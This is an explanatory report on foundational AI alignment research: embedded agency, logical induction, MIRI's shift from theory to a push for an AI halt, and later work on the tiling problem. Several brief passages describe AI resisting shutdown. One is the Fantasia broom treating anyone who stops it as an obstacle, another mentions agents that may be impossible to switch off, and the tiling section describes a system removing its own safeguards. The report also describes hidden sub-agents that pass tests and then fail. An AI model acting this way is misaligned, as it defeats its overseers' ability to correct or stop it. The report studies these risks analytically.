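# Foundational alignment research after 2023: what ended, what continued and whether the category still holds

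## What was foundational alignment research before 2024?

Foundational alignment research is the branch of AI safety that works on the basic concepts and mathematics of agency, learning and goals. Researchers ask what an agent is, what it means to pursue a goal, and how an agent should reason when it cannot think of everything. They want answers that will still hold for AI systems far more capable than today's. For most of the field's history, the best-known organisation doing this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California.

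The problem behind foundational alignment research is how to build an AI system that tries to do what its operators want. This is difficult because the goal a machine can optimise may differ from the goal people mean. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, illustrated this in the talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* with Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. Even without malice, a broom whose only goal is a full cauldron would keep adding water, because each bucket makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full, and anyone who tries to stop the broom is an obstacle to that goal. A slightly wrong goal does little damage when the optimiser is weak, but a strong optimiser can find exactly the cases where the stated goal differs from the intended one.

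### Prosaic and foundational work

By the mid-2010s the researchers who took this problem seriously disagreed about where to start. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, argued that the largest focus of alignment research should probably be "prosaic" artificial general intelligence (AGI). He meant AI that can replicate human behaviour and that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. This is roughly the machine learning of the day with far more computing power. Prosaic alignment is the work of making such systems safe. Christiano held this view even though he committed only to a chance above 10 per cent that AGI would be prosaic.

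He argued that researchers could already write code that might, with enough computing power, produce a superhuman learner, but nobody could write code that would align it, so work could start at once. He also thought that not knowing the details of future systems would slow the work only modestly. Even if the right alignment method depended entirely on some unknown detail, a researcher could bet on the most likely possibility, so knowing the answer in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of that possibility (fourfold if $p$ is one quarter). Finally, alignment research would matter most if AGI came soon, which is also when AGI would most likely be prosaic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, had listed five practical problems of this kind a few months earlier, including how to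 keep a system from causing side effects that its objective does not mention.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that nobody can solve a problem, because that means ruling out every possible solution, and that if aligning prosaic AGI were infeasible, the world would need to find out early. This is a fair reply to a claim of impossibility, but it is a weaker reply to the more modest worry that people who lack the right concepts may build a system that passes every test they can think of and still have no good grounds for trusting it.

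The modest version is close to what MIRI's own theorists defended. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. They argue that the usual concepts of rational agency stop making sense once the agent is part of the world it acts on, and that developers who build powerful optimisers with those concepts will be in a bad position. They do not predict that some future AI will cause a disaster by being bad at counterfactuals. They compare their approach to theoretical computer science, where studying an algorithm nobody could run can explain something about the ones people do run. They admit that the argument for why AI safety needs these particular insights is long, and they do not go through it. *Embedded Agency* therefore explains the puzzles clearly but only sketches why solving them should come first.

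### Four problems for an embedded agent

Demski and Garrabrant, who were both at MIRI, begin with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons, and he is smart enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change.

Existing theory handles Alexei well. The standard idealisation is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an agent that considers every computable environment, gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of the program that generates it, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is always larger than any environment it considers. Emmy is an embedded agent. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts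 as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant derive four problems from these facts and regard them as aspects of a single problem.

In decision theory, the question "what would happen if I did something else?" has no clear meaning for an agent that can work out what it will do. Their example is an agent that knows its own source code and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the five, which would make the first half of $P$ true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten, and in logic a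 false premise implies anything. The agent can therefore prove that if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, $\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$ with $\Box$ for "it is provable that", it follows that $P$ is provable. An agent with enough time to search finds the proof and takes the five dollars, so more thinking does not help.

Embedded world-models are models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of hypotheses and discards the ones that observation refutes, and many of its guarantees assume that the truth is on the list. Emmy's list cannot contain the truth, so her beliefs may swing back and forth forever. The problem is worse because she is part of the world she is modelling, and her model can affect what it describes. If someone has to map the final route of a road under construction, and the builders will read the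 map and build so as to contradict it, no map can be accurate. A related difficulty is that an agent's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, can change. The agent may learn that the things its goal refers to do not appear in its better theory.

The example for robust delegation is a monarch who wants an heir to carry on the monarch's purposes, even in situations the monarch could never have foreseen. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or that keeps learning, must likewise trust something whose choices it cannot predict. Demski and Garrabrant describe two failures that are hard to avoid together. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning run into inconsistency, again through Löb's theorem. Agents that trust their future selves without a reason can put off a task for ever, always confident that they will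 do it later. Work on "tiling" agents, which can approve successors of their own kind, was an attempt to avoid both failures.

Subsystem alignment is about conflict inside one agent. An agent that builds houses may give the stairs to a sub-agent, and a sub-agent that wants only stairs will eventually spoil a house. A more worrying case is a sub-agent nobody meant to create, which can arise when a developer searches a huge space of programs for one that performs well. Testing is a poor defence against this. Suppose a program of length $L$ should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before their first 0. The longest such delay grows faster than any computable function of $L$, so in the worst case no test whose length could be calculated beforehand is long enough. This argument is about arbitrary programs that nobody can inspect and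 proves nothing about any particular neural network, but it shows why these researchers wanted reasons to trust a system other than its record of good behaviour.

### Logical induction

A result from 2016 is an example of what success looked like in this field. It concerns how to be uncertain about things that already follow from what one knows, which is one part of the world-model problem. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a consequence is at least as probable as the statement it follows from, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating anything. Reasoners who have to calculate need a different standard.

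*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) models a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a stock, and a share pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences, called $D_n$ on day $n$. Traders study the price history and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its strategy for day $n$ is at most polynomial in $n$.

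It remains to say when a trader is beating the market, given that most of its shares have not paid out and some never will. The authors value the trader's holdings in every "world" that is still open, meaning every assignment of true and false to all sentences that obeys elementary logic and agrees with $D_n$. If $T_i$ stands for the trades of day $i$, including the cash spent or received, and $W(\cdot)$ for their value in world $W$, the trader exploits the market when the set

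$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

has a lower bound and no upper bound. The trader has risked a limited amount and can gain without limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and a reasoner with such prices is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 on nine shares before then. From that day on, each share is worth a dollar in every open world. By day 1,000 the trader has made $500, and the profit keeps growing, so these prices fail the criterion.

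The same kind of argument also shows what a logical inductor must get right. For example, a program might take ever longer to run and always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. For each input $n$, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but very slow to prove. If the day-$n$ price of the $n$th sentence kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect at least five cents, and repeat, with never more than a dollar at stake. A logical inductor doesn't let traders do this indefinitely, so its prices for these sentences must approach a dollar long before the proofs arrive. For the digits of π, if no efficient method predicts them, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

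The main theorem is that for any such theorem prover a computable logical inductor exists. This was difficult to prove because prices depend on trades and trades depend on prices. For example, the sentence "my price in this market is below 50 cents" is true at 40 cents, so traders should buy, but false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell. The proof requires orders to vary continuously with prices, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells there is a price at which it does neither. This makes it possible to merge traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and find prices that the supertrader cannot exploit.

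Philosophers and mathematicians had spent decades listing properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen and designed their algorithm to meet two of them: it had to be computable, and no efficient betting scheme could exploit it. They then proved that it meets ten more, including good calibration and trust that its later beliefs will be better than its present ones. Getting so many properties from one principle, resistance to exploitation, is good evidence that the principle is natural. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which builds on the framework, calls the framework the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty.

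One of the remaining five properties is approaching certainty about a general law as more and more instances are checked. No computable method can do this and also become fully consistent in the limit. The algorithm lacks two others because it is far too slow to be practical and cannot choose which questions are worth thinking about. Its good behaviour arrives eventually, but nobody can compute a bound on when. "Logical Induction" presents the algorithm as a possible ideal for designing practical methods, not as something to run. The paper also leaves unclear how well a logical inductor handles questions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. The result gave the field a much better theory of belief, but the problem of choice stayed open because the agent choosing between five and ten dollars needs to answer questions of this kind.

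### MIRI's course to 2022

According to an account MIRI published in January 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk and clear reasoning.

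In 2013 MIRI's focus became agent foundations, the part of foundational research that studies how idealised agents decide, reason about themselves and trust their successors. Logical induction and the embedded agency survey both belong to it. MIRI also had a separate agenda for machine-learning systems. Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out its eight research areas and wanted solutions that would still work on systems much more capable than those of the day.

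The larger change came in 2017, when MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that relied far more on programming. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) invited software engineers to join and explained why the organisation would now share less of its research by default. As a result, outsiders learned little about the programme's content. Soares described it as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and said it involved using software and experiments to try to resolve old confusions. Two years later he explained more plainly that MIRI had hoped to find a practical basis for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters that developers use to train neural networks.

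In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares reported that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow for the time they thought remained before AGI. He could not say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

Some readers took this as a verdict on agent foundations, and MIRI staff corrected them. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of foundational theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a model of agency that does not take the boundary between agent and environment as given. The other was infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel that uses sets of probability distributions. The failed programme was still related to agent foundations. Soares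 had written in 2018 that it tackled the same sort of problem from new angles, and that people who saw no value in logical inductors would probably see none in the new work either. Its failure is therefore some evidence against the hope of turning such ideas into a buildable alternative to machine learning in the time available, but it does not affect the theorems themselves.

Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans, wrote up its increasingly bleak view of the world's prospects, and supported both lines of research on a smaller scale. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it before parting with it in 2024.

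## Why did MIRI part with its agent foundations team?

MIRI parted with the team because the people who had set it up no longer expected its kind of theory to produce results before smarter-than-human AI arrived. They also now thought that persuading governments to halt AI development had a better chance, though it was still unlikely to succeed. MIRI changed its strategy for these reasons during 2023, explained the change in January 2024 and announced the team's departure in June. The reasons support doing less theory more strongly than they support parting with the team.

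### From new strategy to separation

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, as it gave up on the programme it had started in 2017. In 2023 it began moving to communication and governance. That February Yudkowsky gave an interview on the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he argued in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. In October MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, would become chief executive. Soares stepped down as chief executive and became president, as Harlan Stewart of the communications team later wrote in MIRI's newsletter.

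Bourgon's strategy update of January 2024 gave MIRI three objectives. The policy objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. Communication was mainly a means to that end. Research continued, and included both alignment work and studies in support of the other two objectives. Bourgon wrote that policy and communication would probably rank above research from then on, but that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding the research team. Readers in January could expect agent foundations to matter less at MIRI, but had little reason to expect it to be gone by July.

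In a separate communications strategy in late May, MIRI more firmly ranked policy, communication and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. The stated objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems) worldwide.

MIRI announced the separation in its June newsletter. Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI improved, they had grown steadily more pessimistic about such work yielding significant results in time and had turned to other priorities. The notice shows how much the team had depended on the two men's optimism about its research. MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar" and did not criticize its theorems.

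### The reasons for putting theory second

Bourgon's case rests on claims about how soon AGI might come, how slowly alignment research moves and how willing governments might be to act. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others.

The new evidence on timing came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI language models behind ChatGPT, which impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected. MIRI's researchers already thought AGI might be near, but the models convinced some of them that building an AI that could destroy the world would take fewer further advances in algorithms than they had thought. This is close to Christiano's suggestion in 2016 that AGI might be prosaic. If this is right, developers can reach AGI without the concepts that agent foundations researchers were looking for, so they don't have to wait for the theory.

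In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away they expected AGI to be, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. One person said 52.

MIRI did not report how many people answered, and in a small group one answer can move the mean a lot. Leaving out the answer of 52 lowers the mean from 14.6 years to 10.4 if ten people took part, and to 12.6 if twenty did. The median is a better summary because one extreme answer affects it much less. It is good evidence that MIRI's own researchers mostly expected AGI within about a decade, but weak evidence about when AGI will come, since people who expect it soon are more likely to take a job at MIRI. MIRI gave no earlier poll for comparison, so the poll cannot show that GPT-4 changed anyone's mind.

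MIRI's staff continue to describe AGI as close. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (October 2026) reported that Soares had stopped saving because he believes advanced AI could cause human extinction within a decade.

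Nine years may be enough time for theoretical work, however. Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction only three years after MIRI made agent foundations its focus. The argument therefore also depends on how much theory is still missing, and MIRI thought the amount was very large. In a written statement for a US Senate forum in late 2023, Bourgon said MIRI remained hopeful that alignment was solvable in principle, but that solving it would take a large research effort that could plausibly last several generations.

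MIRI's conclusion follows easily if the work takes generations and AGI arrives in nine years. But the estimate of generations is a judgement about an unsolved problem, and MIRI supported it mainly by pointing out that the whole field, MIRI included, had made little progress relative to what was needed. One critic replied to the update that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success proves little. The dispute extends well beyond MIRI, but within MIRI the pessimistic judgement was decisive. A staff member who answered the critics was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and admitted to being much less keen on government intervention without it.

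Soares and Yudkowsky also had a reason that had little to do with how soon AGI might arrive. According to a footnote in the update, both believed that people at today's level of intelligence should not be working on technical alignment at all. They wanted people to improve human intelligence first, for instance by "uploading" (running a copy of a human mind on a computer), and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope. But Soares and Yudkowsky, the team's two sponsors, would have had doubts about its work even if AGI had been fifty years away, and the June notice mentions only the shortage of time.

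The political claim was that people outside the field were more receptive than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon attended the Senate forum, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

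These events show that influential people had begun to listen, but they are much weaker evidence that governments would stop a valuable industry. Bourgon himself wrote that policy efforts of this kind "seem very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. His argument is that policy has a better chance than the alternatives, which can be true even if every chance is tiny. But nobody knows how to measure such small probabilities, and a moderate change in the estimates could reverse the ranking.

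### What MIRI could have done instead

MIRI's senior leaders considered ways of keeping the team, including giving it a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal entity of its own. The group would have had restricted funding, which donors give for one purpose only. MIRI already had this kind of arrangement with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. MIRI wrote that parting ways "made the most sense" but gave no further reason.

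A shortage of money does not explain the choice. At the end of 2024, MIRI expected its spending for the year to total $5.6 million and its reserves to be $16 million, enough for just over two years. It was less sure about future income because it did not know whether donors who had funded alignment research would also fund communication and policy. But with restricted funding, MIRI would have taken on little of that risk, since the team's own supporters would have paid for its work.

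A better explanation may be that a team does badly inside an organisation that does not believe in its work. Some people who wanted the research to continue came to accept the separation for this reason. They thought an independent group could choose its own agenda, control its own budget and raise money from funders who disliked MIRI's politics. MIRI could take controversial positions without the researchers having to answer for them. This is a sensible case for a separate institution, but the researchers had no such institution when they left.

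Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new strategy, and Bourgon printed her objection in a footnote to the update. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought that beyond that its comparative advantage lay more in research. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from new regulation in the next one to three years. She wanted MIRI to give regulators and government scientists technical arguments, with experimental evidence where possible, whereas the update favoured philosophical arguments for the public.

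Thiergart wanted more staff for experiments and more work on safety standards, including how regulators could properly use measurements of AI systems. She was not defending agent foundations as it stood, but her plan would have drawn on the team's experience for theoretical frameworks. This suggests one new focus the team might have taken, although MIRI never said what sort of new focus it considered. The proposal would also have meant asking people who had spent years on problems of logic and self-reference to work on regulation.

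MIRI adopted part of her plan without the theorists. It set up a Technical Governance Team to do technical research in support of regulation, and Thiergart was one of the team's first two members.

### Is a pause any use without theory?

The most common complaint about the separation was that it did not fit MIRI's own plan. Critics argued that a pause in AI development is valuable only if someone uses the time to solve the alignment problem, so an organisation that calls for a pause should want to protect the few people who work on the hardest part of it.

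A little arithmetic helps here. Let $h$ be the chance that governments impose a halt, $a$ the chance that researchers solve alignment if there is a halt, and $b$ the chance that they solve it if there is none. The chance that they solve it at all is

$$P = ha + (1-h)b.$$

MIRI's leaders thought $b$ was close to zero, which leaves $P \approx ha$. The critics are right that both factors matter, because if nobody does the research, $a$ is zero and a halt achieves only delay.

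MIRI can answer that the two factors are very unequal. If, for illustration, $h$ is 5 per cent and $a$ is 50 per cent, raising $h$ by one percentage point adds half a percentage point to $P$. Raising $a$ by one point adds only a twentieth of a point, because the research helps only in the unlikely event of a halt. An organisation that is equally good at both kinds of work should therefore work on bringing about a halt. But people are seldom equally good at both, and a specialist in mathematical logic may be able to raise $a$ but do almost nothing to raise $h$. The calculation supports MIRI's decision to hire communicators and policy researchers, but it does not show that Garrabrant's team should have been doing anything else.

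The calculation also leaves out how long the halt lasts. MIRI wants a halt that lasts until humanity's understanding has changed drastically. If that takes generations, a few years of earlier theory hardly matter, because there will be time to train new theorists. In a halt of two or three years, a team that already knows the subject would be very valuable. Critics who expect any real pause to be short or fragile therefore have good reason to want the research continued now. They can make much the same argument about Soares and Yudkowsky's hope for smarter humans, who would presumably benefit from whatever earlier researchers had worked out.

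When readers put the complaint to MIRI after the June notice, a staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The staff member thought it was good on balance that the research existed, and said MIRI remained open to alignment projects, including ones that would be valuable only if a pause happened.

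This shows that MIRI did not want a pause without research, but it does not explain why MIRI declined to fiscally sponsor the team. Sponsorship would have cost MIRI little and kept together a line of work that the staff member was glad to see continue. The expectation that MIRI would sponsor more alignment research can be checked against what it has done since.

### MIRI since the separation

The Technical Governance Team is now the main home of research at MIRI. When Stewart announced it in 2024, it consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI wanted five to eight people by the end of the year. Its tasks included answering government consultations and looking for weaknesses in Responsible Scaling Policies, AI companies' own rules on which safeguards a more dangerous model would need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out the team's research agenda.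 The agenda covers misuse, war between great powers and irreversible authoritarian rule as well as loss of control over AI, so it is much broader than alignment.

Much of the team's work is about how a halt could work, for example whether inspectors could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances in AI capabilities but let people keep the safe applications they already have. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses humans in every field.

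The communications team's largest project was Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares still think that people lack the knowledge to build such a system safely. Agent foundations research was meant to provide that knowledge, but they have given up on getting it in time.

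The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. Journalists disagreed sharply about it, and some dismissed it outright. In its appeal to donors that December, MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking, but that it was too early to judge its effect with confidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) adds that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026.

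The December appeal, MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, tested whether donors would support the new strategy. MIRI asked for $6 million. About 350 people gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants for work on the long-term future, added $1.6 million in matching money. The appeal raised $3.4 million in total, well short of the target, but it was still MIRI's most successful fundraiser. More than half the donors were new, although returning donors gave 62 per cent of the individual donations.

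In early 2026, MIRI received larger gifts of $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). Together with the fundraiser, they roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Uncertainty about money may have contributed to the team's departure in 2024, but MIRI can now afford a small theory group if it wants one. It plans to use its stronger finances for new hires and more ambitious projects, and its published hiring plans are for communication and governance.

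MIRI now says on its website that its earlier efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem. Its June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, introduced a daily AI news and commentary service and reported an opinion article in *The Hill* that called for the US government to lead a global halt. MIRI's Technical Governance Team had compared four ways for governments to respond to AI that is on course to surpass humans, and judged a halt the only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

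In November 2026 MIRI started an advertising campaign with a video that it hoped to show in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user rcc (2026) complained that the advertisement neither defined superintelligence nor gave any reason to think it would kill people. MIRI's newest posts in early December include a memo on why people may be unable to switch off AI agents that have learned to support themselves, and a collection of Chinese government statements on AI governance.

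The claim that the public and governments would listen has held up better than many people would have guessed in 2023. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development or pause it for a while, and by late that year chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees were calling for a possible slowdown. Governments have been harder to persuade. At a forum he hosted in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said the US Senate had not seriously discussed the threat to humanity.

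Alignment research at MIRI has not grown the way the staff member expected in 2024. In December 2025 MIRI wrote that it continued to support "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its median budget for 2026 set aside about $2.3 million of $8 million for research, and that $2.3 million also funds most of its governance work. In its June 2026 newsletter, MIRI announced no alignment results and six new research papers, all by the Technical Governance Team for an AI governance workshop at a large machine-learning conference.

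## What did agent foundations researchers do without MIRI?

Agent foundations researchers kept working on much the same problems, at first separately and with little money. Abram Demski, a former MIRI theorist, and two new collaborators proved theorems about when an agent can trust its own successor. Other researchers worked on the related question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have the inner structure of one. By September 2026, Demski was working again with two other former MIRI theorists, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, at Resolution, a new non-profit for theory-led alignment research.

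### Looking for money and a home

Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) in August 2024. He explained that discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time that year, and that grant applications and job searches then took more. People inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue with roughly the same research. He opened a page on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly, because he preferred getting money from people who valued the work to justifying it repeatedly in applications.

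That autumn Demski offered to supervise newcomers at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, without funding for it. In *Seeking Collaborators* he wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on his main subject and was still doing so. By January 2026 he had grants and donations for 2025 and 2026 and was looking for money for 2027, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*.

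Supporters of the team also tried to set up a new organization for it, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. According to someone involved, AFFINE received only relatively small amounts, and the researchers still seemed likely to apply for money individually. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* lists a 2025 grant of $79,000 from the fund to AFFINE for a project called Algorithm Design, which might support one researcher for a while but not a team.

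AFFINE has since become mainly a way to find and train new theorists. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar for thirty people, with Demski among the mentors. It told participants to work on ambitious theory and avoid problems on which they could make significant progress in a month. The organisers think that funders and training programmes reward quick, easily judged results, which draws talented newcomers away from the hardest questions. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, but it is far too early to know whether any of them will produce new theory. According to Manifund's *AFFINE Event-Prep*, a funding request, the organisers have scheduled a second seminar for January and want to add a longer fellowship and eventually a hub to support research organisations.

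Garrabrant's main publication after leaving was *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), which extends a theory of causation he had begun at MIRI. Researchers usually describe causes with a graph of arrows between variables, but such graphs work badly when some variables are exact functions of others, as the temperature of a gas is a function of the motion of its molecules. The paper instead describes every possible outcome as a combination of separate factors and treats each variable as a function of those factors. Two variables are "structurally independent" if they depend on no factor in common, and the paper extends this definition to cases where the value of a third variable is already known. Its main theorem is that variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution in which the factors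 are independent. Eisenstat was a co-author, so at least some of the old collaboration continued without a shared employer.

### The tiling problem

Demski mainly works on the tiling problem, which is part of what the embedded agency survey called robust delegation. An agent that can rewrite itself or build a better agent has to decide whether to trust the new version. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so they repeat over time as a tile repeats across a floor. This matters for safety because an AI system that would remove its safeguards if it could is in effect working against its developers, who must make sure it never gets the chance.

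Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in 2013 for agents that reason by formal proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but has more computing power. The agent cannot predict what the successor will do, because the successor will find proofs that it has not found itself. It can, however, study the successor's program and prove that, for every action $b$,

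$$\text{the successor does } b \;\to\; \Box\,\text{safe}(b),$$

where $\Box$ again means "it is provable that". To approve the successor, the agent needs to know that $b$ really is safe, which takes one more step:

$$\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \;\to\; \text{safe}(b).$$

An agent with sound axioms cannot take this step for every action. The step seems harmless because it only expresses confidence in axioms that the agent already relies on for everything it does. But by Löb's theorem, which also explains why the agent choosing between five and ten dollars went wrong, a formal system can prove $\Box S \to S$ only if it can prove $S$. An agent that could prove the extra step for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Sound axioms rule this out, so the agent cannot approve its equal in this way.

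An agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms than its own. If the agent's axioms include the claim that everything provable in some smaller system $T$ is true, it can trust a successor that uses $T$. That successor can trust only something weaker than $T$, so each generation can prove less than the one before. This is a problem for an agent that wants its successors to reason better than it does.

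### What Demski has proved

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust as a preference and no longer requires an agent to prove that its successor is safe. An agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to make any of a particular set of possible changes. It decides this by comparing expected utilities, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any agent tiles.

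Many agents fail even this weaker test because of the way they make decisions. In one standard puzzle, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that acts on its latest information refuses. If it anticipates this before the flip, it has a reason to change itself so that it would pay.

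Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this. An updateless agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays the $10. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. Any plan that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They call this theorem "not very satisfying", because an agent that has settled everything in advance has no later self to trust.

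Dai's original version chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self has less than a one-third chance of pressing green, it expects to earn more by pressing red, and it can end up with $5 when it could have had $10. An agent in this position would gain by modifying itself, so any theorem has to exclude such cases.

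The paper's main theorem does so. Suppose the agent could force its later self to take some action $c$. With $u$ for utility, $a$ for the agent's ordinary actions now and $a'$ for its later self's actions, the proof runs roughly as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{force } c] \;\le\; \max_{a,\,a'} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a \text{ now},\ a' \text{ later}] \;\le\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid a \text{ now}].$$

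The first inequality holds because forcing $c$ is worth no more than an ordinary action followed by a later self that does $c$ anyway, and that pair of actions is worth no more than the best pair. The second holds because the agent knows its later self will use the same decision rule and expects that rule to do as well as the best later action. The best ordinary action is therefore at least as good as any self-modification. The agent reaches this conclusion without knowing what its later self will do, whereas a proof-based agent could not reach the same conclusion about an agent equal to itself.

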